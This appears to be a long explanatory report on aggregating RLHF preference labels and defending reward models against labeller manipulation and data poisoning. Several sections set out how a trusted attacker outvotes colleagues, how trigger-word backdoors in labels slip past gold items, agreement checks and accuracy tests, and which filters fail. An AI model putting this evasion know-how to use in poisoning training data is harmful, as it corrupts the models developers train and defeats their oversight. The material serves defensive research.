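Step 3 uses the formula

P(t is right) ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …,

where π(t) is how often t is the right answer overall, and Cⱼ(t, yⱼ) is the rate at which labeller j gives the answer yⱼ when t is right.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each label the same 100 items a or b. All three agree on 60 items. On the remaining 40, the other two outvote Ana on 6, Ben on 10 and Cal on 24. For simplicity, assume that the correct label is a as often as b, and that each person is as likely to mistake a for b as b for a.

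| | Start | After one round | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's estimated accuracy | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Ben's estimated accuracy | 90% | 89% | 87% |
| Cal's estimated accuracy | 76% | 73% | 72% |
| Chance that Ben and Cal are right when Ana disagrees | 100% | 65% | 41% |

Ana begins with a slightly better record than Ben and a much better one than Cal. By the end, the procedure outputs Ana's label on all six items where the other two disagree with her.

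The method assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. If Ana and Ben secretly copied the same chatbot, they would always agree, and the method would end up rating both as 100% accurate. Cal's estimated reliability would then measure only how often Cal agreed with the chatbot.

### Reliability weighting on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this procedure to preference data, with "tie" as a third possible answer. They kept the most probable answer for each item and dropped the items where that was a tie. They weighted each remaining item according to how strongly its labellers agreed, counting reliable labellers for more.

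With four equally reliable labellers, these weights range only from 0.50 for an evenly split item to 0.88 for a unanimous one, and a three-to-one item gets 0.59.

The researchers trained two models with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on labels made by weighting every labeller equally. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after adjusting for length.

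| Data | Training method | Llama 3 8B: equal, reliability-based | Qwen2.5 7B: equal, reliability-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No preference training | 30.3% | 49.1% |
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.6%, 38.3% | 50.8%, 52.0% |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 60.5%, 63.3% | 73.1%, 80.1% |
| MultiPref | IPO | 42.0%, 42.9% | 54.6%, 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.8%, 31.8% | 44.3%, 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 28.6%, 40.3% | 31.0%, 38.5% |
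| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 38.7%, 38.8% | 47.6%, 48.2% |

Across all three measures the paper reports, the reliability-based version did better in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. The largest gains came with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where the ordinary version had left both models worse than before training. For Qwen, every version trained on HelpSteer2 scored below the untrained model on the measure in the table.

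Most of the benefit came from re-estimating the labels. With DPO on MultiPref, Llama's win rate was 37.5% using only the re-estimated labels and 35.8% using only the agreement weights, compared with 35.6% for ordinary DPO. Re-estimation also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2, so the final models trained on fewer contested items. Dropping the items that labellers had marked as least certain gave 36.1%, which suggests that removing doubtful items explains only part of the gain. Huang and colleagues didn't test dropping the items with the most mixed labels.

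The HelpSteer2 results provide little evidence about individual people because the public data doesn't identify labellers. The researchers instead treated the first label on every item as one person's work, the second as another's, and so on. This produced six "labellers" for a dataset that about 1,000 people had labelled. These six differed in their scoring patterns, and their estimated reliability ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, but these figures can't be used to identify an attacker.

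MultiPref does identify its labellers. Their reliability averaged 0.65, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Scores below 0.4 mostly belonged to people who had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A strict cap on each labeller's share would put many more people in that position.

### Trust concentrates influence

Reliability weighting also conflicts with share caps more directly. In the two-answer version, the vote of a labeller with estimated accuracy q has weight log(q / (1 − q)). This is 2.94 for a labeller who is 95% accurate and 0.85 for one who is 70% accurate, so one 95% labeller outvotes three 70% labellers. With three labels per item, the 95% labeller would decide every item shared with two 70% labellers. A cap on the number of labels wouldn't prevent this. If ten of 100 labellers were 95% accurate, the rest were 70% accurate and all did equal work, each of the ten would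 hold 2.8% of the voting weight while supplying 1% of the labels.

A patient attacker can earn this trust by labelling ordinary items well, which also helps to hide the poisoned labels. Suppose an attacker with 95% accuracy reverses 100 of their 2,000 labels. The procedure would count most of the reversals as correct, because when the attacker disagrees with two colleagues who are each 70% accurate, the attacker's answer has an estimated 78% chance of being right. Even if the procedure counted every reversal as a mistake, the attacker's estimated accuracy would fall only to about 90%, and they would still outvote the two colleagues.

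*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) studied this weakness in systems that collect numerical answers from a crowd. Malicious workers who chose their answers carefully could substantially increase the error on the items they targeted, even though the system weighted workers by their estimated reliability.

A developer can keep part of the benefit by using reliability only to lower the weight of a vote, never to raise it above an ordinary labeller's. A trusted attacker then can't outvote two ordinary colleagues, although a real expert can't either.

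Another option is to score labellers on their own consistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes checking whether each person gives the same answer at a later date, under different wording, and with the responses in a different order, and whether their answers to related questions are consistent. This protects an honest dissenter with stable views, whom a comparison with the majority would penalise. It does little against a disciplined attacker, who can also answer consistently.

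When each item has only one label, a developer can estimate the reliability of the label instead of the person. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the observed label as

½ + (w − ½)m,

where m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the model agrees with the label. A weight of 1 trusts the label, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. The method relies on most comparisons being reliable and on a reasonable initial fit. A private trigger could defeat it if the initial model has already learned to agree with the poisoned labels.

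### How one labeller can win by exaggerating

Labellers with equal shares of the work can still have unequal influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues study k labellers who each judge the same number of items. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and the developer wants the model that gives the labellers the highest average reward. The method under attack estimates each labeller's weights separately and then adds them up.

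Their proof uses an example with five labellers and three features. Four labellers give the first feature a weight of 1 and ignore the others. The fifth gives a weight of 1 to the second feature only. Nobody gives the third any weight. Response a scores 0.990 on the first feature and 0 on the others, while response b scores 0, 0.1 and 0.995 on the three features respectively.

With honest labels, response a has a total reward of 3.96 and response b has 0.1, so the method chooses a. The fifth labeller then pretends to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 4, the largest the method allows. Response b now appears to be worth 3.98, so the method chooses it. The fifth labeller gains 0.1, and the group's true total falls from 3.96 to 0.1.

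The labeller can do this with ordinary binary choices by always picking the response with more of the third feature. But the example requires the honest labellers to have much weaker preferences than the method allows. With 100 labellers, each honest labeller's weight would be 1/99 of the maximum.

Pooling everyone's labels in one reward model limits this kind of exaggeration. If four people choose at random with respect to a feature and the fifth always favours it, 60% of the labels favour it. This gives the feature a score lead of 0.41, however strongly the fifth person claims to feel. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that pooling can behave like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people rank it above the others. Under that rule, people can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival lower than they think it deserves.

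### What it costs to remove the incentive to lie

A method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with k labellers can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average reward, which is 1% with 100 labellers.

The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which states that if a deterministic voting rule can choose among three or more options and nobody can gain by lying, the rule must always follow one fixed voter. Suppose that voter's favourite response is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to everyone else, while another response is worth nearly 1 to everybody. With k voters, the rule picks a response worth about 1 in total when the other is worth nearly k. Choosing the voter at random doesn't avoid the problem. The loss is much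 smaller when people mostly agree.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies strategyproof rules for choosing between two responses. One rule holds a separate majority vote on each question the model will face. Labellers state which response they prefer but not how strongly, so they can't exaggerate their preferences. The drawback is that 51 labellers with a slight preference outvote 49 with a strong one.

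Another such rule picks one labeller at random and follows their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary pooled RLHF produces the same average result in an idealised case, where people always choose the response they prefer and each person has the same share of every kind of question. This gives developers another reason to assign items at random and equalise shares, since the second condition no longer holds if labellers choose their own items.

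Strategyproofness only removes the incentive to lie. Someone who sincerely wants a harmful model can label honestly and still receive their share of influence.

### The median and its assumptions

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method takes the median of the labellers' estimated weights for each feature. It gives a better result but leaves labellers a small incentive to lie. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method selects the model with the best worst-case reward across the medians that the uncertainty allows. In the five-person example, the median weight on the third feature is 0, so the exaggeration has no effect.

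The guarantee holds only if rewards are weighted sums of known features and the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Real responses often break the second condition, since adding detail usually adds length. Each labeller's items must also cover the full range of things the model might do, which is impossible if only the attacker knows the trigger word.

Under these conditions, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per person. Four times as many labels halve the limit. The model's shortfall from the best possible result is at most of the order of

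√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the items cover the best model's behaviour. The second term grows with the number of labellers. With 100 labellers and 10 features, it falls to 1 only when each person supplies 100,000 labels. Actual performance could be much better than this limit, but the paper contains no experiments.

The first term depends on the median approaching the average as more people take part. This holds when preferences are symmetrical but can fail when they are skewed. If seven people in ten don't care about a feature and three give it a weight of 2, the average is 0.6 and the median is 0, and adding more people in the same proportions doesn't close the gap. Because extreme values have little effect on the median, it filters out the sincere preferences of this minority just as it would filter out exaggerated ones.

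Developers could also pay people for truthful answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that do this without a known right answer by basing each person's payment on how their answers relate to other people's. Simple versions pay for agreement, which could discourage honest dissent. An attacker may also value influence more than the payment. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

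### Training that tolerates some reversed labels

Some training methods limit the damage from poisoned labels without identifying who gave them, but their guarantees depend on what they assume about the errors. Xu and colleagues' method estimates each label's chance of being wrong. They prove that it can recover the clean preferences if the errors fit the method's model, but an attacker has no reason to produce errors that do.

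Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume a limit on how many labels the attacker reverses, but nothing about which ones. They use the same simplified form of DPO as in their earlier work on attacks, in which reversing a given label always changes the training gradient by the same amount. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage reversing each label could do. If the attacker can reverse at most K labels, the simplest defence is to remove the K items whose labels could do the most damage if reversed.

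The guarantee limits how far the gradient can move from what clean data would give:

difference ≤ bias + Kδ / (N − K).

Here N is the number of items, and δ is the largest potential for damage among the items that remain. The bias comes from removing items that may have been good. If training also stays within a bounded region, the difference between the final models is also bounded, though the bound can be loose.

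The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and reversed 30% of the labels. The table shows how far each model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean data, where 0 means identical. The extra penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting point.

| Training method | No attack | Random reversals | Most damaging items reversed | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
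| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removal | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Removal with extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Removing items worked very well when the attacker had reversed the labels on exactly those items, but it made the targeted attack slightly more damaging, because only 42% of the labels reversed in that attack were on removed items. The correction for random errors was the best defence against random reversals and by far the worst against the targeted attack. A developer who tests a defence only on random noise could therefore choose one that helps an attacker.

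An attack of this size is unlikely on a large project. Yang and colleagues also tried smaller targeted attacks on three datasets of 6,000 comparisons each, using a simpler distance measure that isn't comparable with the one above.

| Labels reversed | Reddit: ordinary, defended | Anthropic: ordinary, defended | UltraFeedback: ordinary, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015, 0.030 | 0.015, 0.039 | 0.010, 0.024 |
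| 10% | 0.035, 0.034 | 0.034, 0.048 | 0.024, 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076, 0.038 | 0.083, 0.066 | 0.049, 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.110, 0.039 | 0.120, 0.071 | 0.071, 0.030 |

The defended version combines removal with the extra penalty. With 5% of labels reversed, it moved the model further from the clean result than the attack did. At higher levels, most of its benefit came from the penalty. With 20% of the Reddit labels reversed, the penalty alone reduced the distance to the clean result from 0.074 to 0.039, and also removing items brought it only to between 0.036 and 0.039.

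The developer also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are poisoned, and the guarantee fails if K is too low. A cap on each labeller's share gives a way to set it. Under a 2% cap, two attackers can poison at most 4% of the labels, so K should be at least 4% of the dataset. But in these tests the defence did more harm than good at close to that level, so the cap itself may be more useful than the training method that relies on it.

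*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) likewise assumes a known limit on the number of reversed labels. In its setting, the learner gets only one label per item. A developer with several labellers can request more, which is often a simpler remedy.

### When a minority should lose the vote

Voting can't distinguish attackers from a sincere minority. If only 10% of labellers recognise a phrase as a slur, they win just 2.8% of three-label votes on it, the same share as attackers with 10% of the labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites research showing that the majority can be systematically wrong when a statement targets a group that few labellers belong to.

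Whether the minority should win depends on why the developer is consulting labellers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them. Labellers may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public.

| Question | Role that Coyne recommends | What a dissenting label means | Suitable treatment |
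|---|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgement | Probably a departure from the designers' wishes | Majority vote |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | A mistake, or knowledge that the others lack | Majority vote, with more weight for proven expertise |
| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a song? | Evidence about community standards | Part of the answer | Soft target |
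| Should the model take a position on a disputed election? | Authority | A vote by someone entitled to one | A rule that the developer can justify as fair |

A majority vote usually removes error when the question is one of fact, but when it is about community standards, the vote discards the division of opinion that the developer wants to measure. Where labellers have authority, majority rule may be fair if people who lose on one issue can win on another. It is harder to defend when the same group always loses.

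The roles also affect decisions made before anyone combines the labels. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extending the designers' judgement because OpenAI selected labellers partly for agreement with its researchers, which is consistent with its stated aim. The same selection would defeat the purpose of a project meant to represent the public, because it excludes people for holding different views. Reliability weighting based on agreement would have a similar effect.

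Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities and combining each set in its own way. A developer could then settle questions about doses by vote and preserve annotators' disagreement about offensiveness, but someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts.

### Pluralistic methods and how people can manipulate them

Pluralistic methods are designed to preserve differences of opinion in the finished model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that present the range of reasonable answers, models that adopt a perspective the user chooses, and models whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's opinions. It also recommends that developers state whose opinions a model is meant to reflect, whether those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group.

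The case for these methods is that a single reward model already favours some people, often without anyone deciding that it should. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) found that the resulting model changes with who gives the ratings, what scale they use and how the developer handles disagreement. Jury learning, one alternative, models each labeller separately and lets the developer choose how much weight each group receives.

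Attackers can also exploit group weights. Suppose a project has 100 labellers in four groups and gives each group a quarter of the weight. If one group has only five members, each of them holds 5% of the total, five times an equal share. An attacker who falsely claims to belong to that group gains the same advantage.

Methods that protect whoever is worst off can reward people for pretending to be badly off. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two labellers and a method that chooses the response with the higher minimum reward. Response a is worth 0.5 to both people, while b is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. The method correctly chooses a. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike a feature that only a has, a appears to be worth nothing to them and the method switches to b. The first labeller then gains at the second's expense.

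To reduce these risks without giving up on minority views, developers can verify group membership where it affects a person's weight, apply the share cap after adding group weights, and recruit more people from small groups so that each member needs less extra weight. Keeping the original labels also lets them recombine the data if they later find that a group's votes came from one person with several accounts.

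## Finding manipulated labels and checking that the safeguards hold

A developer who has kept everyone's original labels can search them for manipulation. The usual checks compare a labeller's choices with trusted answers, colleagues' choices or the labeller's own earlier choices. These checks quickly find people who choose at random, but they are much worse at finding someone who labels honestly nearly all the time and poisons a few well-chosen items.

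### Gold items

A gold item has an answer the developer trusts, and the software mixes it in with the ordinary items without marking it. Suppose honest labellers get 95% of gold items right. A labeller who picks at random gets half of them right, which is noticeable within about ten gold items. One who reverses a tenth of their labels gets 86% right, which takes about 50 to notice.

Gold items work only where one response is clearly better, for example because the other contains a factual error or dangerous instructions. They also become less effective with reuse, because labellers who see the same items again, or discuss them with each other, learn to recognise them and answer them honestly. The developer writes the gold prompts, so none of them contains an attacker's private trigger, and the attacker in Rando and Tramèr's experiment would have scored as well on them as any other labeller.

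### Agreement with colleagues

The overlap set covers items that have no trusted answer, but honest people disagree so often on these that a dishonest labeller is hard to spot. If honest labellers match a colleague at rate a and the manipulator matches at rate b, the number of shared items needed is about

n = [(1.645 √(a(1 − a)) + 0.842 √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]².

The two constants set a 5% chance of accusing an honest labeller and an 80% chance of catching the manipulator. When normal agreement is 73%, kappa is 0.46, so reversing a tenth of the labels lowers agreement by 4.6 points, to 68.4%. The formula then gives 595 items.

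| Share of labels reversed | Shared items needed at 73% agreement | Shared items needed at 63% agreement | Gold items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 350 | 11 |
| 10% | 600 | 2,150 | 50 |
| 5% | 2,300 | 8,600 | 180 |
| 1% | 58,000 | 213,000 | 3,800 |

Catching a labeller who poisons an eighth of their work takes about 380 shared items by this standard. At the earlier figure of 240, the expected drop equals two standard errors, and a developer who stopped there would miss the labeller about half the time.

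When attackers are rare, a 5% false-alarm rate means that most flagged labellers are honest. On a project with 99 honest labellers and one attacker, the test flags about five honest people and has an 80% chance of flagging the attacker. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises the number of shared items needed to detect an attacker who reverses a tenth of their labels from about 600 to almost 1,500.

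Honest labellers also differ in how conventional their tastes are. If their true agreement rates vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, many honest labellers will differ from the average by as much as 4.6 points, the drop that manipulation causes. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then catch fewer than half of such manipulators, even with unlimited shared items.

### Repeated items and pay

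A developer can also show labellers the same item twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with having an expert check the labels. In the paper's model, a labeller judges a fraction η of items carefully and guesses on the rest.

In one calculation, even an expert who knew exactly how the population divides on each item would need to check at least roughly 100 to 500 labels per person to bring the error rates down to a reasonable level on three of four preference datasets. The fourth, from Skywork, required far fewer because its preferences are mostly clear. If each person produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to inspect several hundred of them, so the company might as well hire the expert to do the labelling.

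In a simpler test that only counts matches, the chance of a match is

½ + ½(2m − 1)η,

where m is how often a fully careful labeller would match the expert, or would match their own earlier choice. A repeated item therefore reveals more than an expert's check if careful people agree with themselves more often than with the expert. The next table applies the sample-size formula to two labellers, one careful on 95% of items and the other on 80%.

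| Compared with | Match rate m | Items needed to tell the two apart |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | 63% | 3,800 |
| An expert | 73% | 1,100 |
| The labeller's own earlier choice | 68% | 1,900 |
| The labeller's own earlier choice | 90% | 200 |

Liu and colleagues expect careful people to be quite consistent, which would favour using repeated items as a check. But in a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choice only 68% of the time after three days. At that rate, repeated items are a better check than an expert's labels if the expert agrees with careful labellers 63% of the time, but a worse one if the expert agrees with them 73% of the time. A developer should measure how often labellers repeat their own choices on a trial batch before relying on repeated items.

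For routine work, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In the paper's example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The paper also suggests a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per labeller. By the formula above, 13 repeats are enough to catch someone who always guesses if honest labellers give the same answer again 80% of the time, but 44 are needed if honest labellers do so 68% of the time.

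Liu and colleagues also studied two ways to base pay on these scores, a bonus for everyone above a threshold and pay that rises steadily with the score. They measured how far each falls short of the result the company would get if it could directly observe how carefully annotators work. With n checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay, the fastest rate possible for any contract, and to 1/√(n log n) under the threshold bonus. Going from 100 to 400 checked items cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its size under steadily rising pay and to about 44% under the threshold bonus.

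This research concerns people who guess to save effort. A disciplined attacker also answers consistently, so pay based on self-agreement would reward them.

### Timing and topics

Two 300-word responses take about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so an annotator who chooses between them in eight seconds has not read them. Reviewers can use timing logs to detect this carelessness, as well as simple scripts and some secret use of chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing unusually fast labels and setting realistic time limits, since time pressure makes even honest annotators rely on superficial features.

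The logs can show problems with labellers' working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these conditions may systematically change what labellers reward, and that a reward model could learn the change. It presents this as plausible and testable. If the software assigns items at random, a developer can test for the effect by comparing choices from the first and last hours of a shift. Timing data will not reveal an attacker who works at a normal speed.

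Comparing agreement by topic is more useful against deliberate manipulation than comparing overall agreement. Suppose colleagues also label 250 of a labeller's items, 20 of them about vaccines, and the labeller reverses only those 20 labels. Overall agreement falls by 3.7 points, or 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. On the vaccine items, agreement falls from 73% to 27%, a drop of more than four standard errors. To see this, the developer needs a vaccine category with enough shared items in it.

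### Why rare triggered labels escape

A list of topics to check won't include a trigger word that only the attacker knows. Suppose a labeller writes their own prompts, supplies 1,000 labels and reverses ten of them, all on prompts containing the trigger. If a random tenth of items gets two extra labels, only about one of the ten reversed labels will be on an item that gets them. The two other labellers will probably outvote the attacker on that item. But when honest labellers agree 73% of the time, each of them is also outvoted by two colleagues on about 13% of shared items, or 34 out of 250, so one more would not stand out.

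A developer who doesn't know the trigger could test every word against every labeller's choices. With 10,000 words and 100 labellers, that is a million tests, so some odd patterns will appear by chance. But if 95% of honest people would pick the safe response, the chance of an honest labeller making six harmful choices in a row is 0.05⁶, or about one in 64 million. Six triggered labels would stand out even among a million tests. Where honest people match a colleague only 73% of the time, about 13 triggered labels would be needed.

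This search needs a second opinion on every item, either from another labeller or from a model trained without the suspect's labels. It would miss triggers that aren't single words. It would also flag honest labellers with strong preferences, such as someone who always rejects answers with bullet points, so a match justifies reading the items but doesn't prove sabotage.

The reward model's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the poisoning either, even if the test includes the trigger. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the poisoned reward model preferred the harmful response on 57.5% of triggered pairs, compared with 26.7% for the clean one. If 0.5% of the test items contain the trigger and carry the attacker's labels, this difference raises overall accuracy by 0.15 percentage points. That is too small to detect on a test of 2,000 pairs, where the standard error is about 1 point.

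*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) also found that corrupted labels did not show up in pairwise accuracy but did change the distribution of reward margins, the gaps between the model's scores for the two responses. Detecting this change required either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and according to the paper, neither is available in standard deployment. A developer who knows which labeller gave each label can at least train the extra models.

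### Retraining without some of the labellers

To see how one person's labels changed the reward model, the developer can retrain it without them and compare the two versions. The comparison should focus on the scores each version gives, and it should include the labeller's own prompts, since a trigger may not appear anywhere else. Comparing the finished chatbots would reveal little about one person's influence because, as Liu and colleagues point out, developers pool everyone's labels and often add AI-generated data.

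Checking each labeller with a separate training run takes 100 extra runs for 100 labellers. A method that needs fewer runs splits the labellers randomly into two halves, trains a model on each half, and uses each model to check the other half's labels. Two colluders who share a trigger still escape detection if they are in different halves, but a random split puts them in the same half almost half the time. With five random splits, which take ten training runs, there is about a 97% chance that they share a half at least once. Five colluders all end up in the same half in only about 6% of splits, so larger groups are much harder to isolate.

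A model trained only on other people's labels can help find the labels someone has reversed, but a reviewer still has to read many honest ones. Suppose a labeller supplies 1,700 labels and reverses 212 of them, and the model predicts honest choices 73% of the time. It will contradict about 155 of the reversed labels and about 400 honest ones. Reversed labels then make up 28% of the contradicted labels, compared with 12.5% of everything the labeller supplied. That may be enough for a reviewer who reads all the contradicted labels to notice a strange word that keeps appearing. If the labeller reversed only 17 labels, they would make up less than 3% of the contradicted labels.

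Automatic filters based on reward scores can do worse. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested two of them against poisoned preference pairs for image generators. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, the better filter caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs and the other caught 4.5%, slightly fewer than random flagging would catch. Attackers have different ways to hide in images, but these results are a reason to test any filter on deliberate attacks before trusting it.

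### Tracing harm back to labels

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a label without retraining. The developer first collects some test cases with known good answers. Let L be the model's loss on those cases, ℓ its loss on one training label, N the number of training labels and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing the label changes the test loss by approximately

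(1/N) ∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ.

The two gradients show which changes to the model would reduce each loss, and H⁻¹ adjusts for how easily the model moves in each direction. A negative result means the model would do better on the test cases if the label were removed. Adding up the results for all of one person's labels estimates that person's effect.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applied influence functions to reward models. The method detected complex labeller biases in existing preference datasets and could also guide non-expert labellers towards experts' judgements. *SAFER* (2025) examines the reward model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates that activity into simpler features, to find the preference labels that matter most for safety.

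Influence functions depend on the choice of test cases. If a safety team has found a prompt that produces a harmful answer, the method can point to the labels that made the answer score well, and so to the person who gave them. If none of the test cases contains the trigger, the attacker's labels will look harmless. This makes the method better suited to investigating a known failure than to searching for unknown ones.

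### What happened when researchers filtered out inconsistent labellers

Once a check has scored each labeller, the obvious next step is to remove those with the worst scores. Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of doing this in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were.

Two very similar items rated by the same person counted as an inconsistent pair if the ratings were at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 36% of pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, the figure is 20% in the main text and about 55% in an appendix. The typical participant's rate of 56% fits the higher figure better. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 and 0 to two nearly identical requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems.

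For the filtering test, they used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings.

A score near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the person's ratings varied. The researchers read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

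In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, so removing inconsistent people makes the group's verdicts stricter. The paper reports that this changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The test, described in an appendix, repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt and took a vote. Seventeen verdicts changed when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. Since there are 150 prompts, the 18.6% appears to combine the two counts, and removing the inconsistent half alone would have changed about 11%.

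The scores formed a continuous range with no gap between good and bad labellers, so any cut-off would be a judgement about how much variation to accept. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation, so a developer couldn't have used them to screen out inconsistent people in advance.

Careful judgement may also be scored as inconsistency. Suppose two people each have an overall variance of 1,000. On five prompts in one theme, the first gives ratings of 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, and the second gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Their scores are about 0.02 and 1.0, so the second person looks as if they had no real preferences. But if the five prompts range from mild to severe, the second person has distinguished between them better. A labeller who condemns everything on a sensitive theme gets an excellent score, which could explain part of the link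 between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

### Suspicious labellers who may be honest dissenters

Removing people for disagreement would have the same problem, and it would affect minorities most. If only a few labellers recognise a slur, they will consistently disagree with their colleagues about it. A check by word or topic will easily flag them, and their pattern will look just like an attacker's.

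The developer should therefore read the flagged items and have them relabelled before taking work away from anyone. It can send them to several new labellers, without saying why, and ask the original labeller to explain a few choices. If the new labellers disagree with each other, the original labeller probably holds a view that others share. Sabotage is more likely if nobody else makes the same choices and they all favour one company or all depend on whether one odd word appears.

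The developer can also retrain without the person's labels and see what changes. If the changes mostly concern a disputed question of manners, there is little reason to exclude that person. In the meantime, the software can stop giving them sensitive items or give their labels on those items less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise recommend a human review before excluding anyone who falls below a threshold.

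### What official rules require

China has the most specific rules. Its State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued two national standards in April 2025, and both took effect that November. One of them, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025; GB/T 45654-2025), covers the basic safety of generative AI services. The person who labels an item may not also review it in the same task, and at least one reviewer must approve every safety item. Providers must also inspect their models regularly for backdoors. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, questions how enforceable its stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese AI companies.

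The companion standard, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025), covers only labelling and lists data poisoning among the problems it addresses. When several labellers disagree, an arbitrator decides, and the project records the decision. Logs must be detailed enough to trace how people handled the data. Randomly chosen labellers who did not work on the batch carry out the manual checks. If more than 5% of safety items fail verification, the whole batch is void.

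SAMR's draft *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) barred anyone from holding more than one role in the same task. The final version only separates labelling from reviewing, so it doesn't expressly stop a labeller from arbitrating a dispute about their own label.

These rules would make it harder for one person to attack safety items, since somebody else has to approve each one. If 5% of labellers and 5% of reviewers were hostile and the software paired them at random, both people would be hostile on only 0.25% of items. But a reviewer who sees the label first isn't judging independently, and one who approves hundreds of items a day may miss a lot. Neither standard's labelling rules require several labellers per item or cap anyone's share. A single reviewer or arbitrator could decide a large part of the data, so a share cap should cover those roles too.

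The 5% limit for voiding a batch is also far above the 0.5% poisoning rate that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model. At 0.5%, a random check of 200 items has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned item, which the checker still has to recognise. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 600 items.

European and American guidance is more general. The EU's AI Act calls on providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect data poisoning, but lets them choose which. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes poisoning attacks and possible defences in a voluntary guide. Joint guidance from American security agencies in 2025 recommends tracking where data came from and using digital signatures. A signature can prove that nobody altered a label after the labeller submitted it, but a hostile labeller's poisoned label would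 also carry a valid signature.

### Records for an outside assessor

Safeguards need testing because written procedures don't show whether they work. Trusted staff can use ordinary accounts to submit labels that follow a harmless secret rule. The developer then counts how many the checks find and removes all the planted labels before training. If the checks find all of 30 planted labels, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%, so the test needs to be larger or repeated. The planted labels should include rare ones that follow a secret rule as well as random mistakes.

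Under GB/T 45674, assessors carry out typical operations on the labelling platform and check that the log records them correctly. An assessor could do the same here, then request the following records, with code numbers in place of labellers' names.

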